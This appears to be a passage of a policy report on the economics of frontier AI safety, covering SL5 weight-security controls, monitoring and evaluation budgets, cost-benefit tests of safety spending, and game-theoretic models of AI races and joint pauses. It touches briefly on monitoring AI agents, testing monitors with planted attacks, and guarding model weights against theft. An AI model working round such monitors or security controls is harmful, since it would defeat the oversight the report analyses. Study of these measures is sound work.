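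The draft contains about 40 controls, written as additions to an existing US government catalogue. It concentrates on those that a company must arrange years ahead. The basic requirement is that the developer trains its models and uses them internally on a network with no connection to the outside world. The weights are kept in more restricted parts of this network, called weight enclaves, each inside a single building. Only tested and digitally signed code may run in an enclave, so researchers cannot write a new experiment and run it immediately.

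A physical limit on outgoing data prevents anyone from copying the weights quickly, even if every other defence fails. For example, if the weights occupy two terabytes and the link carries one megabit per second, copying them would take about 185 days. But the same link could carry the text of only about 600 AI agents, each producing 50 tokens (fragments of text, about four characters long) per second. These numbers are invented. Thiergart and colleagues let each company choose its own limit, and suggest removing a model's intermediate reasoning before its answers leave the enclave, which would make room for more agents. Training one model across several sites may be impossible under the limit, because larger transfers must travel on encrypted physical media.

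The buildings need continuous walls, floors and ceilings, double-door entrances and shielding against radio emissions. They can have no wireless devices, and no windows unless safety codes require them. Two authorised people must always be present in the secure areas. Employees with the greatest access would complete a disclosure form modelled on the US government's, sit for interviews, and be rechecked every 13 months. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting can be good enough against such attackers.

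AI chips have the longest lead times. The standard calls for chips that can keep a model secret even from the computer they are attached to, encrypt data passing between chips and resist physical tampering. Manufacturers must design in these features before production begins, and today's commercial chips lack some of them. A developer that waits until it needs SL5 will be too late to influence the design of the chips it can buy.

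Because the SL5 network has no outside connections, a company cannot serve the public from it. It could sell less sensitive models from ordinary data centres, but it would lose the revenue from its best model. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) offers a partial answer, a purpose-built SL5 site that runs finished models without training them. The design divides the site into strictly separate parts connected by data diodes, devices that physically let data travel in only one direction. It uses formal verification, a form of mathematical proof, to establish that the rules for moving data between the parts work as intended.

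RAND thinks such a site could be built with today's proven technology. But its software is fixed, its connections are limited and few people can enter, so RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It would be a poor fit for an ordinary commercial service, which has frequent updates and millions of users.

### What security costs

No one has published a price for taking one developer from SL3 to SL4 or SL5. The best available figure comes from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, which proposes in an essay that the US government and industry jointly build full-scale SL5 facilities. It estimates that these would need "tens of billions in funding" and recommends starting with small pilot sites.

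Much of that money would buy chips, power and buildings that a developer would need anyway. If we assume that a facility costs $20 billion and that security adds a quarter to that, the extra cost would be $5 billion, or $1 billion a year over five years. Adding security later may cost much more. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the policy research institute IAPS, argues that building it in from the start is simpler and cheaper, and sometimes the only option.

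If security work delays construction, the delay adds its own cost. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), another think tank, modelled an illustrative 100-megawatt data centre in the United States and found that opening a year late would cost it more than $500 million over its lifetime. If the loss grew in proportion, a site ten times as large might lose $5 billion, which is also the assumed extra cost of securing the $20 billion facility.

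Lost productivity among researchers may cost more than the buildings. Thiergart warned in 2025 that the strict separation of information typical of secret government programmes would bring "prohibitive productivity costs" to AI companies. RAND's specialists agreed that the threat was real and that strong security would be expensive, but disagreed, mostly about whether the protection was worth the price. They were more sharply divided over physical measures such as shielding, which people from the intelligence services generally considered essential and some cybersecurity specialists thought unnecessary or poor value.

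Nobody has measured how much security rules reduce productivity, but even a small loss would be expensive. Anthropic's research and development spending ran at about $19.5 billion a year in the first half of 2026. If the rules made that spending 1% less productive, the company would lose work worth about $195 million a year. A 10% loss would cost nearly $2 billion a year, twice the annual cost of the extra construction above.

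A company can postpone most of this loss by preparing for SL5 without yet adopting it. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to activate SL5 within six months of deciding to. Developers would reserve suitable sites and order suitable chips now, while their researchers kept working normally. However, a company that decided it needed stronger protection could wait up to six months to get it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that, without a special effort, developers will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5.

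### The cost of delay

Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for a new base model by more than a month to strengthen its protection against theft of its model weights, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). In its prospectus, the company did not put a price on the delay, but warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress compared with competitors and affect its revenue.

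Anthropic earned about $5.7 billion a month in the third quarter, but postponing a new model by a month would cost it far less than that, because customers would keep paying for the existing models. The company would lose only the additional sales that the new model would have brought. Anthropic's annualised revenue, which projects a full year from a recent short period, reached $65 billion at the end of July, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The research firm Sacra estimates that it reached $80 billion by the end of October, which implies that annualised revenue grew by about $5 billion a month.

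In the worst case, a month's delay would set all of that growth back by a month and the company would never catch up. Its revenue would be about $420 million lower in every later month, or $5 billion over a year. If only a quarter of the growth depended on the new model, and the company caught up after three months, it would lose about $310 million in revenue. The estimates differ only because they rest on different assumptions about customers and competitors, and the company's records could not show which are right. In both cases, the loss of profit would be smaller than the loss of revenue.

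A pause may also leave chips idle. If a paused training run had been using $300 million of compute a month, and half the chips had no other work, the pause would waste $150 million a month. A company with a queue of other experiments might waste almost nothing. Anthropic, which rented $5 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter, probably had other uses for its chips.

Competition can make a short delay more expensive. Nolan reported that Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from about 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, and that price cuts and discounts reduced third-quarter growth by about $600 million. Mowshowitz attributes much of the slowdown to a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with its rivals', though he also mentions seasonal effects. He also takes the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it can automate its own research.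 If that is right, a month's delay to a model that speeds up research would also delay the models it helps to build, and the total cost could exceed the lost sales.

On the other hand, a restricted release may win customers. In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to its Mythos model, which was unusually good at hacking, to a consortium of partners. A security expert told Fortune (2026) that this kind of caution "plays really well with the chief security officers of the world", who help decide what large companies buy. Anthropic could still earn money from the model without releasing it to the public. The consortium's members paid five times the price of Anthropic's Opus model, R&D World reported, while the company offered up to $100 million in free use and $4 million in donations for security work. Another researcher told Fortune that Anthropic might have had reasons besides safety for limiting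 access.

### An illustrative annual budget

The table below estimates the cost of safety work at an imaginary developer with $60 billion in annual revenue. The developer spends $10 billion on inference for customers and $20 billion on research and development, including $15 billion on compute. These figures and the table's assumptions are illustrative. The table includes only a placeholder for outside checks.

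| Item | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research staff | 100 people at $0.6m: **$60m** | 250 at $1m: **$250m** | 600 at $1.5m: **$900m** |
| Compute for safety research | 1% of research compute: **$150m** | 6%: **$900m** | 20%: **$3,000m** |
| Evaluations | 4 rounds at $5m: **$20m** | 8 at about $13m: **$100m** | 12 at $50m: **$600m** |
| Monitoring compute | 2% of inference: **$200m** | 6%: **$600m** | 20%: **$2,000m** |
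| Staff answering alerts | 25 people at $0.4m: **$10m** | 50: **$20m** | 250: **$100m** |
| Security | Maintaining SL3: **$50m** | Moving to SL4, preparing for SL5: **$300m** | SL5 construction $1,000m, vetting and guards $200m: **$1,200m** |
| Outside checks | **$5m** | **$20m** | **$50m** |
| **Total spending** | **$495m** | **$2,190m** | **$7,850m** |
| Research output lost to security rules | None | 2% of research and development: $400m | 10%: $2,000m |
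| Sales lost to mistaken interventions | None | 0.5% of revenue: $300m | 2%: $1,200m |
| Sales lost to a month's delay | No delay | A quarter of growth, for three months: $310m | All growth, for a year: $5,000m |

The total excludes the last three rows because lost sales are not spending, and a company would save some costs on the sales it did not make. The research budget also already covers the lost research output.

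In the middle version, compute for either safety research or monitoring is enough to take the total past $1 billion. Everything else comes to $690 million. Adding research compute raises this to $1.59 billion, while adding monitoring compute instead raises it to $1.29 billion. In the low version, the company could double its research staff, evaluations and security and still spend $625 million. If it instead monitored all its inference at OpenAI's rate, its total would rise to about $2.3 billion.

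The middle version costs a little under 4% of the imaginary company's revenue, and the high version about 13%. If the company would have bought half of the middle version's research staff, research compute and security anyway, the safety protocol would add about $1.5 billion. Monitoring would make up $600 million of that. The cost of monitoring would double if the company's inference bill doubled, but the cost of evaluating each new model need not change.

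## How much spending would the risk justify?

Thorough safety work might cost one large developer nearly $8 billion a year at most. That spending would be worthwhile for society if it reduced the yearly chance of a disaster that killed a million people by about 1 in 1,800. It is hard to find out whether it would, because estimates of the risk differ by a factor of ten or more, and there is even less evidence on how far spending reduces it.

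### A test for any safety budget

Spending passes an ordinary cost-benefit test if S < Δp × V, where S is the amount spent, Δp is the resulting reduction in the probability of a disaster, and V is the value of what the disaster would destroy.

Governments already value lives when they write safety rules, using the "value of a statistical life", which reflects what people will pay to avoid small risks, not what any particular person's life is worth. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one death on average. That is the current figure in the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), up from $9.1 million for 2012. The department updates the figure for prices and incomes.

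If each death is valued at $14.2 million, a disaster that killed a million people would cost $14.2 trillion, and reducing its chance by 1 in 10,000 would be worth $1.42 billion. To break even, an annual budget of $495 million, the low estimate for one large developer, must reduce the chance by about 1 in 29,000. A budget of $2.19 billion, the middle estimate, must reduce it by about 1 in 6,500. If the disaster would kill all of the roughly 340 million people in the United States, the middle budget would break even with a reduction of 1 in 2.2 million.

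No experiment can detect a change of 1 in 6,500 in the chance of something that has never happened. A developer can measure how often its monitoring catches a planted attack, but someone must still judge how many disasters that would prevent. The break-even figure is only the reduction in risk they would have to expect for the spending to be justified.

A budget can also pass the test and be too large. Suppose the first $1 billion prevents $5 billion of expected harm and the second prevents only $200 million. Spending $2 billion passes, but stopping at $1 billion would be better. The best budget is the one at which the last dollar prevents one dollar of expected harm.

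The economists Gordon and Loeb showed in 2002 that, under broad assumptions, the best computer security budget never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies their result to controls on AI agents. At $14.2 million per death, a 1-in-1,000 chance of a million deaths is an expected loss of $14.2 billion, so the ceiling would be a little over $5 billion.

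### A share of the whole economy

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, applied this kind of reasoning to the whole US economy. In his model, people decide how much income to give up during a dangerous period of about ten years, at the end of which AI either kills everyone or does not. They maximise

u(c) + [1 − δ(x)] × βV

where c is what they consume, x is what they spend on reducing the risk, and u(c) is the satisfaction they get from consuming. The chance of extinction after that spending is δ(x). V is the value of the rest of their lives, and β discounts it because it lies in the future. Spending more makes people poorer now but more likely to survive.

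Jones starts from a 1% chance of extinction. He assumes that money can remove at most half of this risk, and that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. After spending X years' worth of GDP, the remaining risk is 0.5% + 0.5% × (½)^X. He values a life at $10 million, about 180 times the average American's annual consumption of $56,000, and at first gives no weight to future generations.

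With these assumptions, Jones finds that the United States should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade. He also ran 10 million simulations with other values, including risks from zero to 2%. The best share averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the simulations. One percent of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year (Gilson, 2026). For comparison, Jones points out that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to limit a mortality risk of about 0.3%, though he does not claim that this was the right amount.

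However, spending 15.8% of income fails the basic test. Over ten years, it adds up to nearly 1.6 years' income, or about $88,000 per person at $56,000 a year. By the formula above, it reduces the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Because people will be ten years older by the end of the period, Jones values the rest of a life at $7.5 million then, or about $6.8 million after discounting. The reduction in risk is therefore worth about $23,000 per person, so people would pay almost four times what they gained.

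The cause seems to be a mix-up of units in the March 2025 draft. Jones measures spending in ten-year blocks but the value of a life in single years of consumption, which makes a life look ten times too valuable compared with the spending. The last column below shows the results of solving his equations again with matching units.

| Chance of extinction without spending | Best share of GDP in the draft | Best share with matching units |
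|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15.8% | 0 |
| 2% | 23.2% | 0 |
| 5% | Not given | 8.3% |
| 10% | Not given | 15.8% |
| 1%, counting one future generation | 29.5% | About 5% |

In the model, the best amount to spend is zero whenever the first dollar prevents less than a dollar of expected harm. This happened in 33.1% of the draft's simulations, when the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. With matching units, the best amount would probably be zero in most of the simulations. At a risk of 1%, the first dollar prevents only about 42 cents of harm, and spending becomes worthwhile only above a risk of about 2.4%. In the abstract of his later book chapter, Jones still concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP is justified in most cases.

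Counting future generations can raise the recommended spending from nothing to more than a trillion dollars a year. In the last row of the table, Jones adds one future generation the size of today's population and values each of its lives at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, argue that governments should not rely on such reasoning because it would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today. They think standard cost-benefit analysis already supports much more spending on preventing catastrophes. In this model, that is true for AI only if the risk is above 2.4% or spending reduces it more effectively than Jones assumes.

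Safety spending may well reduce risk more than the model assumes, at least at first. The model assumes that it takes about $31 trillion to remove half of the removable risk. At that rate, a developer's $2.19 billion budget would reduce the chance of extinction by only about 1 in 4 million. The first precautions at a company that trains the most capable models could do far more, because the company can start with the cheapest and most obvious ones.

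A rougher calculation in the same paper allows for this. Jones supposes that 1% more spending would reduce the risk by 0.01% of its current level. Multiplying 0.01 by a 1% risk and by 180 years' consumption gives 1.8%. Correcting the units for a ten-year period gives 0.18% of GDP, or about $56 billion a year. Both assumptions about effectiveness are guesses, and one leads to zero spending while the other leads to tens of billions of dollars a year.

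The size of the risk is just as uncertain. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses a scenario in which unrestrained development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, and also tests much lower figures. None of these numbers comes from observed disasters. But in the corrected model, a 5% risk, the survey's lower figure, justifies spending about $2.6 trillion a year, while a 1% risk justifies spending nothing.

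At the higher estimates, not building such AI at all may be a better response than spending. Growiec and Prettner (2025) find in *The Economics of p(doom)* that even if AI raised economic growth to 30% a year, a society should build it only if the immediate extinction risk were below 0.28%. But Jones found in earlier work that fairly large risks could be worth taking if AI also prevented deaths from other causes.

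### A third of the research budget

A simpler proposal is to spend a set fraction of the budget on safety, without trying to calculate the risk. In October 2023, a week before the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, VentureBeat reported that leading AI scientists had called on companies and governments to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, the final version of Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), appeared in *Science* in May 2024 with 25 authors.

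The one-third share that Bengio and colleagues proposed for safety is best read as a statement of priorities, because they did not calculate it. They argued that safety research was badly neglected, with only an estimated 1–3% of AI publications devoted to it, and that being unprepared would be far worse than preparing too early. Both points support spending more, but neither shows why the share should be a third rather than a tenth or a half. They also describe the amount as "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities", but a company that spent a third on safety and the rest on capabilities would still spend twice as much on capabilities.

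The one-third target also covers more than safety research in the narrow sense. It includes reducing bias in AI systems and building defences against attackers who use AI, as well as understanding how models work and testing them for dangerous abilities. A company could come closer to the target by counting work it already does in these areas.

OpenAI spent $7.81 billion on research and development in 2024, according to Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, which drew on the company's audited accounts. TechSpot put the 2025 figure at $19.18 billion. A third of this spending therefore rose from $2.6 billion to $6.4 billion in a year, and is probably higher now. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reported that the company's spending accelerated sharply in the second half of 2026.

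For Anthropic, a third would be about $6.5 billion a year at the rate it spent in the first half of 2026. That is six to eight times its estimated spending on safety compute, though the estimate leaves out salaries. The quarterly amount would be about $1.6 billion, or 9% of the $17.5 billion in total operating expenses that Nolan reported for Anthropic in the third quarter.

Spending $6.5 billion a year would break even if it reduced the yearly chance of a disaster that kills a million people by about 1 in 2,200. That may be plausible, but setting spending at a fixed fraction of research budgets can produce too much or too little as circumstances change. If chip rents doubled, the dollar amount would rise with no increase in danger. The danger could also grow while a company's research budget stayed the same, if the company discovered a cheap way to make its models much more capable.

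### How much money the field can use

Safety researchers are scarce, so a large budget could become available before there are enough of them to use it. At about $5.5 million a person for compute and pay, $6.5 billion would support about 1,200 people, more than three times the full-time safety staff that Olson counted across four companies.

There is little direct evidence on whether a team that size could use the money well. OpenAI's Superalignment team was short of compute, which shows unmet demand at a much smaller scale but is only weak evidence of what a team would do with billions.

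Some problems may also need new ideas more than bigger experiments. Bengio and colleagues write that developers cannot solve the main safety problems just by using more computing power to train larger models. They think some cases may require "leaps of progress", and they do not know whether these will come in time. They still expect more research to help, because many of the problems have had few people working on them. But if progress depends on a rare insight, doubling the budget may bring that insight only slightly sooner.

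AI agents already lead about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research and development work, and they could ease the shortage of people by turning compute into research labour. They are most useful for safety work when a program can check the result, as when they search for jailbreaks or improve a detector on known examples of misuse. They are less useful for deciding whether a model that passes every test is safe, because people must judge the argument and the agents may share the faults they are looking for. If agents produce 1,000 results a week and 100 researchers can each check two, 800 go unchecked. Agents also speed up capability research, so safety research advances relative to it only if agents help safety research more.

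The shortage of researchers matters less for other safety spending. A developer that monitors only the riskiest tenth of its inference needs only more chips to monitor all of it. It can also hire guards and build secure rooms. A company that had run out of good research projects could therefore still spend more on safeguards, although Bengio and colleagues meant their one-third share for research and development.

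Some safety research also makes models more capable, which can change the result of the cost-benefit test. Suppose a $1 billion programme reduces the chance of a disaster that kills a million people by 1 in 10,000. It prevents $1.42 billion of expected harm, so it passes. But if its results also speed up capability research and leave less time to prepare, they might add back 40% of the risk the programme removed. It would then prevent only about $850 million of expected harm and fail, unless the more capable models were worth enough to make up the difference.

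This overlap can also reduce the progress a company gives up when it moves compute from capability research to safety. Gan considers a regulator who must fix safety's share of compute without knowing how safety research works. In one of his main cases, the fixed share could leave the chance of catastrophe up to 5.9 percentage points higher than a better-informed choice would. Knowing whether safety work also advances capability would eliminate that gap, because the regulator could then justify requiring more of it. Knowing only whether safety research was unproductive would not reduce the gap.

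## Why might a company spend too little on safety?

A company that acts only in its own interest will usually spend less on safety than would be best for everyone, because it pays the full cost of caution but bears only part of the harm from an accident. Quartz reported that investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in late May 2026. If a disaster killed a million people and wiped out a company of that size, the owners' loss would equal about 7% of the value of the lives lost, using the US government's figure of $14.2 million per death.

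This changes which safety budgets look worthwhile. The middle budget for one large developer, $2.19 billion a year, breaks even for society if it reduces the yearly chance of such a disaster by about 1 in 6,500. For owners who count only the losses on their shares, the reduction must be about 1 in 440. A reduction of 1 in 2,000 would prevent $7.1 billion of expected harm to the public but only about $480 million of expected losses to the owners. Managers may care about the public too. Anthropic, as a public benefit corporation, must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of other people its conduct affects. But a company that wants to be careful also has to worry about less careful rivals.

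### Two companies that would both rather be careful

Suppose two equal companies, A and B, each earn $10 billion a year before safety costs, and a thorough safety programme costs $2 billion a year. A company that cuts the programme adds 1.5 percentage points to the yearly chance of an accident. An accident would cost each company $100 billion, whichever caused it, because customers and governments would turn against the whole industry. A company that cuts the programme while its rival keeps it also releases its models sooner and takes $1 billion of profit from the rival. These invented figures give the following expected yearly profits.

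| | B is careful | B cuts safety |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A $8.0bn, B $8.0bn | A $5.5bn, B $9.5bn |
| **A cuts safety** | A $9.5bn, B $5.5bn | A $7.0bn, B $7.0bn |

Company A gains $1.5 billion by cutting safety spending, whatever company B does. It saves $2 billion, is $1 billion better off in the market and expects to lose $1.5 billion from accidents. B faces the same choice, so both cut, and each ends up with $7 billion instead of the $8 billion it would have had if neither had cut. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It would remain even if cutting won no customers, because A would still save $2 billion and expect to lose only $1.5 billion, while B would bear the other half of the industry's accident losses.

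A penalty deters a company from cutting safety spending if the expected penalty (its size multiplied by the chance of punishment) is more than $1.5 billion a year. If a regulator catches the cuts half the time, the fine must exceed $3 billion. At California's maximum of $1 million per violation, the state would have to prove about 1,500 violations a year to reach $1.5 billion.

An agreement can also work, but a promise alone doesn't change the figures in the table. Each company needs a way to find out whether the other is cheating, and must be ready to stop being careful if it is. Suppose they agree to be careful for three years. If A cheats from the start and B finds out after a month, A gains $125 million in that month and then loses $1 billion a year for the rest of the term, a total of about $2.9 billion. If B doesn't find out for two years, A gains $3 billion and loses only $1 billion.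 Cheating pays if it goes unnoticed for more than about 14 months. It also pays in the last weeks of any fixed term, when B has little time left to respond, so an agreement without a known end date is more likely to hold.

However, an agreement between companies protects the public only when the companies want caution. Suppose the accident would cost each company $50 billion instead of $100 billion. Each would then earn $8.5 billion if both cut, more than the $8 billion they earn if both are careful, so they would have no reason to agree to be careful. If the accident also killed 10,000 people, each company's cut would still cost the public about $2.1 billion a year in expected harm. Only a penalty, or managers who care about the public, would then make the companies careful.

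### Do more competitors make the race more dangerous?

Much of the theory of AI races builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each of n teams has an ability drawn at random between zero and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest ability minus safety builds the first powerful AI. The AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the hostility between teams.

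If nobody knows any team's ability, even their own, each team chooses

s = μ / (e × n)

or complete safety if this exceeds 1. By dropping a little safety, a team slightly improves its chance of winning, but makes its AI more dangerous if it does win. With more teams, each is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by choosing a dangerous design. The table shows the chance of disaster that the formulas give when e is 1 and μ is 2, which means that the range of ability is twice the advantage a team gets from dropping every precaution.

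| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own ability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's ability | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams reduce the danger, however, when teams know only their own ability and ability matters far more than cutting corners. With μ at 10, the chance of disaster falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five. This is because only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to come first in a larger field.

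In most later models, a crowded race is worse. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models an industry with a fixed pool of resources, where splitting the pool among more companies shifts resources from safety towards speed. If there are enough companies, they keep racing even when they expect that reaching their goal will leave them worse off. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), her university's public policy school, that a company suffers from a catastrophe whether or not it takes part, so it "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

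*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) instead gives each developer its own computing power, and still finds that risk rises with the number of developers. The model covers the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that outperforms the best human scientists. Three racing developers finish this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. The chance would be 53% with two developers and 81% with four. A common rule chosen to maximise the developers' joint profits would lengthen the period to 69 months and lower the chance to about 6%. The 75% comes from a scenario, and Gan fitted the model to produce the 18-month race, so the comparisons are the useful results.

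Gan also separates the two forces in the example above, the contest for customers and the harm that each company's haste does to its rivals. On average, the contest accounts for about 65% of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule. That share is 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%. Making each company pay for the harm it risks would therefore leave much of the problem unsolved, because companies would still compete for customers.

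Competition can also delay a release. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that companies release products too early when being first brings an advantage, but may wait if they can learn from a rival's experience with a risky one. Releasing too early becomes more likely as the companies' technologies grow more alike.

### Cheaper compute and the safety tax

The models differ more over what happens when companies have more resources. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving every company more resources always brings powerful AI sooner. This increases the chance that it ends in disaster when there are many companies, but can reduce it when there are few, because a company under less pressure spends some of the extra resources on safety.

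*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) attributes underspending on safety to the safety tax, which is the money, speed or performance a developer gives up by making a model safer. In the paper's model, companies buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. Performance p increases with the compute used for it, at a rate set by an exponent β. The odds of avoiding a disaster increase with safety compute, at a rate set by α, but are also proportional to p^(−θ), so they fall as performance rises. A high θ means more capable systems are much harder to make safe.

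Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so that four times the compute doubles the result, and a company starts with odds of 9 to 1 against disaster, or a 10% chance of it. The company then doubles its compute for both purposes. If θ is 0.5, its chance of disaster falls to about 8.5%. If θ is 2, the chance rises to about 13.6%, even though the company spends twice as much on safety. In general, when identical companies compete, more expensive compute makes them safer only if θ is greater than α/β.

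Subsidising the more careful company can also backfire. Jensen and colleagues find that a small subsidy may only intensify the race, and that subsidising a company just slightly more careful than its rivals often makes things worse. In their model, a large enough subsidy to one company brings the chance of disaster close to zero, because its rivals can no longer keep up and it can concentrate on safety. Applying these results directly to policy would be risky, since nobody has measured θ for frontier models and the companies in the model choose only once.

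### Does it help if rivals can see each other?

Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing one another's abilities usually makes teams less safe (see the table above). Later researchers, however, have often found that openness helps. Jensen and colleagues cite research by Emery-Xu and others in which making capabilities public lowers the risk, except in very hostile races where skimping on safety almost guarantees victory.

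In Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two companies can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety knowledge advances steadily at g, a fraction of the companies' top speed, and a disaster becomes possible only when the leading company gets ahead of it. A company's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at rate β. The outcome depends on the hazard, the rate at which disasters strike once the leader is ahead of safety:

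- If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the companies race.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, they can keep pace with safety, and a permanent race is not stable.
- In between, either outcome can last.

With α at 2, β at 1 and g at 0.5, the two limits are 0.5 and 1. Between these limits, both companies would earn more if they slowed down together, but neither can bring that about alone. In one worked example, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start.

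In this model, companies care about the hazard only because a disaster would end their profits, so they may race when the danger to them is small, even if the danger to the public is large. Faster safety research makes restraint easier. If the hazard is a constant 0.6 and faster research raises g from 0.5 to 0.75, the limits fall to 0.25 and 0.5, and the permanent race is no longer stable. But the model assumes that safety knowledge costs the companies nothing, so it can't be used to explain who would pay to speed up the research.

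In this model, as in the three-year agreement above, hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain because a company that accelerates in secret can build a lasting lead before its rival reacts. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside each company could shorten the time a rival takes to react. An earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), found that if a company cannot restart after stopping and is unsure whether its rival is rational, better monitoring may at first make it wait for the rival to stop. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when detection is fast enough.

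Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about what companies can do with information about their rivals. In Armstrong's model, teams choose their level of safety once, so learning about a rival's ability tells them only how close the race is, and they take more risks when it is close. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can respond to what a rival does. Reports on whether a developer is keeping its safety promises are therefore more likely to help than rankings of whose AI model is ahead.

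### Can one company slow down alone?

According to UChicago Harris, the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues implies that if one company can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too. Gan is less hopeful, arguing that when one developer adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only part of the way. After a small change in that developer's pace, rivals may slow down, speed up or not react, depending on the size of the prize for winning relative to what every surviving company keeps.

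People in a laboratory race responded to their opponents' choices. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired volunteers who chose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Each unsafe choice increased the player's own risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Players often chose unsafe development even when the maximum was 90%, and not significantly less often than when it was 60%. An opponent's unsafe choice in the previous round raised the odds that a player would choose unsafe development by roughly 80–90% in the fullest analyses.

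The experiment is only weak evidence that restraint can spread. The researchers turned to the players' reactions after the planned tests had found nothing, and the effect of falling behind, which gave the paper its title, was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. Also, the risk fell only on the player who took it, whereas a shared disaster would harm both players.

Anthropic has been pessimistic about acting alone on safety. Its framework once seemed to promise a pause if the company could not make a model safe. According to the newsletter Memorandum, the February 2026 version called for a pause only if Anthropic was leading the field and the risk of catastrophe was material. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that the world would be no safer if Anthropic stopped while less careful developers continued. Memorandum called this reasoning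 coherent, but said that every participant in every arms race has used it.

The race models give some support to the condition about leadership. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, danger depends on the most capable model in the world, so a pause by the company in second place reduces the danger very little. But developers can disagree about who is leading, and if each believes that another is ahead, nobody pauses. Kaplan's argument applies more to pauses than to other precautions, because a company that monitors its own agents reduces the chance of an accident with them whatever its rivals do.

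OpenAI's rules similarly allow it to lower its safeguards in response to a less careful rival, so both companies' safety rules now depend partly on how their competitors behave.

### Investors, resignations and a call for common rules

In June 2026, days after filing confidentially to go public, Anthropic called for a way to jointly slow or pause frontier development. Quartz reported that, under Anthropic's conditions, several well-resourced developers in more than one country would have to stop together, and each would need to verify that the others had stopped. Without verification, the company wrote, "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous". Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reported that critics had long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", or talking up the dangers of its products to make them seem more impressive.

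Anthropic took much the same position in its prospectus, which Mowshowitz reads as saying that the company will admit outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, found that 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages dealt with risks. One is that Anthropic's models may develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. Another is that a serious incident involving any developer's frontier AI could hurt Anthropic's business, even if its own models were not to blame. The accident in the two-company example works the same way. Lawyers list every risk they can think of to protect a company from later lawsuits, so the length of the list is poor evidence of how the company will behave.

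A stock-market listing could increase the pressure to move quickly. According to Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to list at valuations in the trillions and would have to keep producing better models to justify them. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* describes a scenario in which analysts call Anthropic slow and too safe after OpenAI releases a stronger chatbot. If news of a one-month delay made investors doubt a company's position and its shares fell by 3%, a company worth $1 trillion would lose $30 billion of market value, about a hundred times the $310 million of lost sales in the milder estimate of what a month's delay costs.

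These are predictions, and the actual effect may be smaller. Private investors also want growth, and Anthropic's founders have kept most of the voting power that public shareholders would normally have. A company that lists must also disclose information, such as the training delay that Anthropic revealed in its prospectus.

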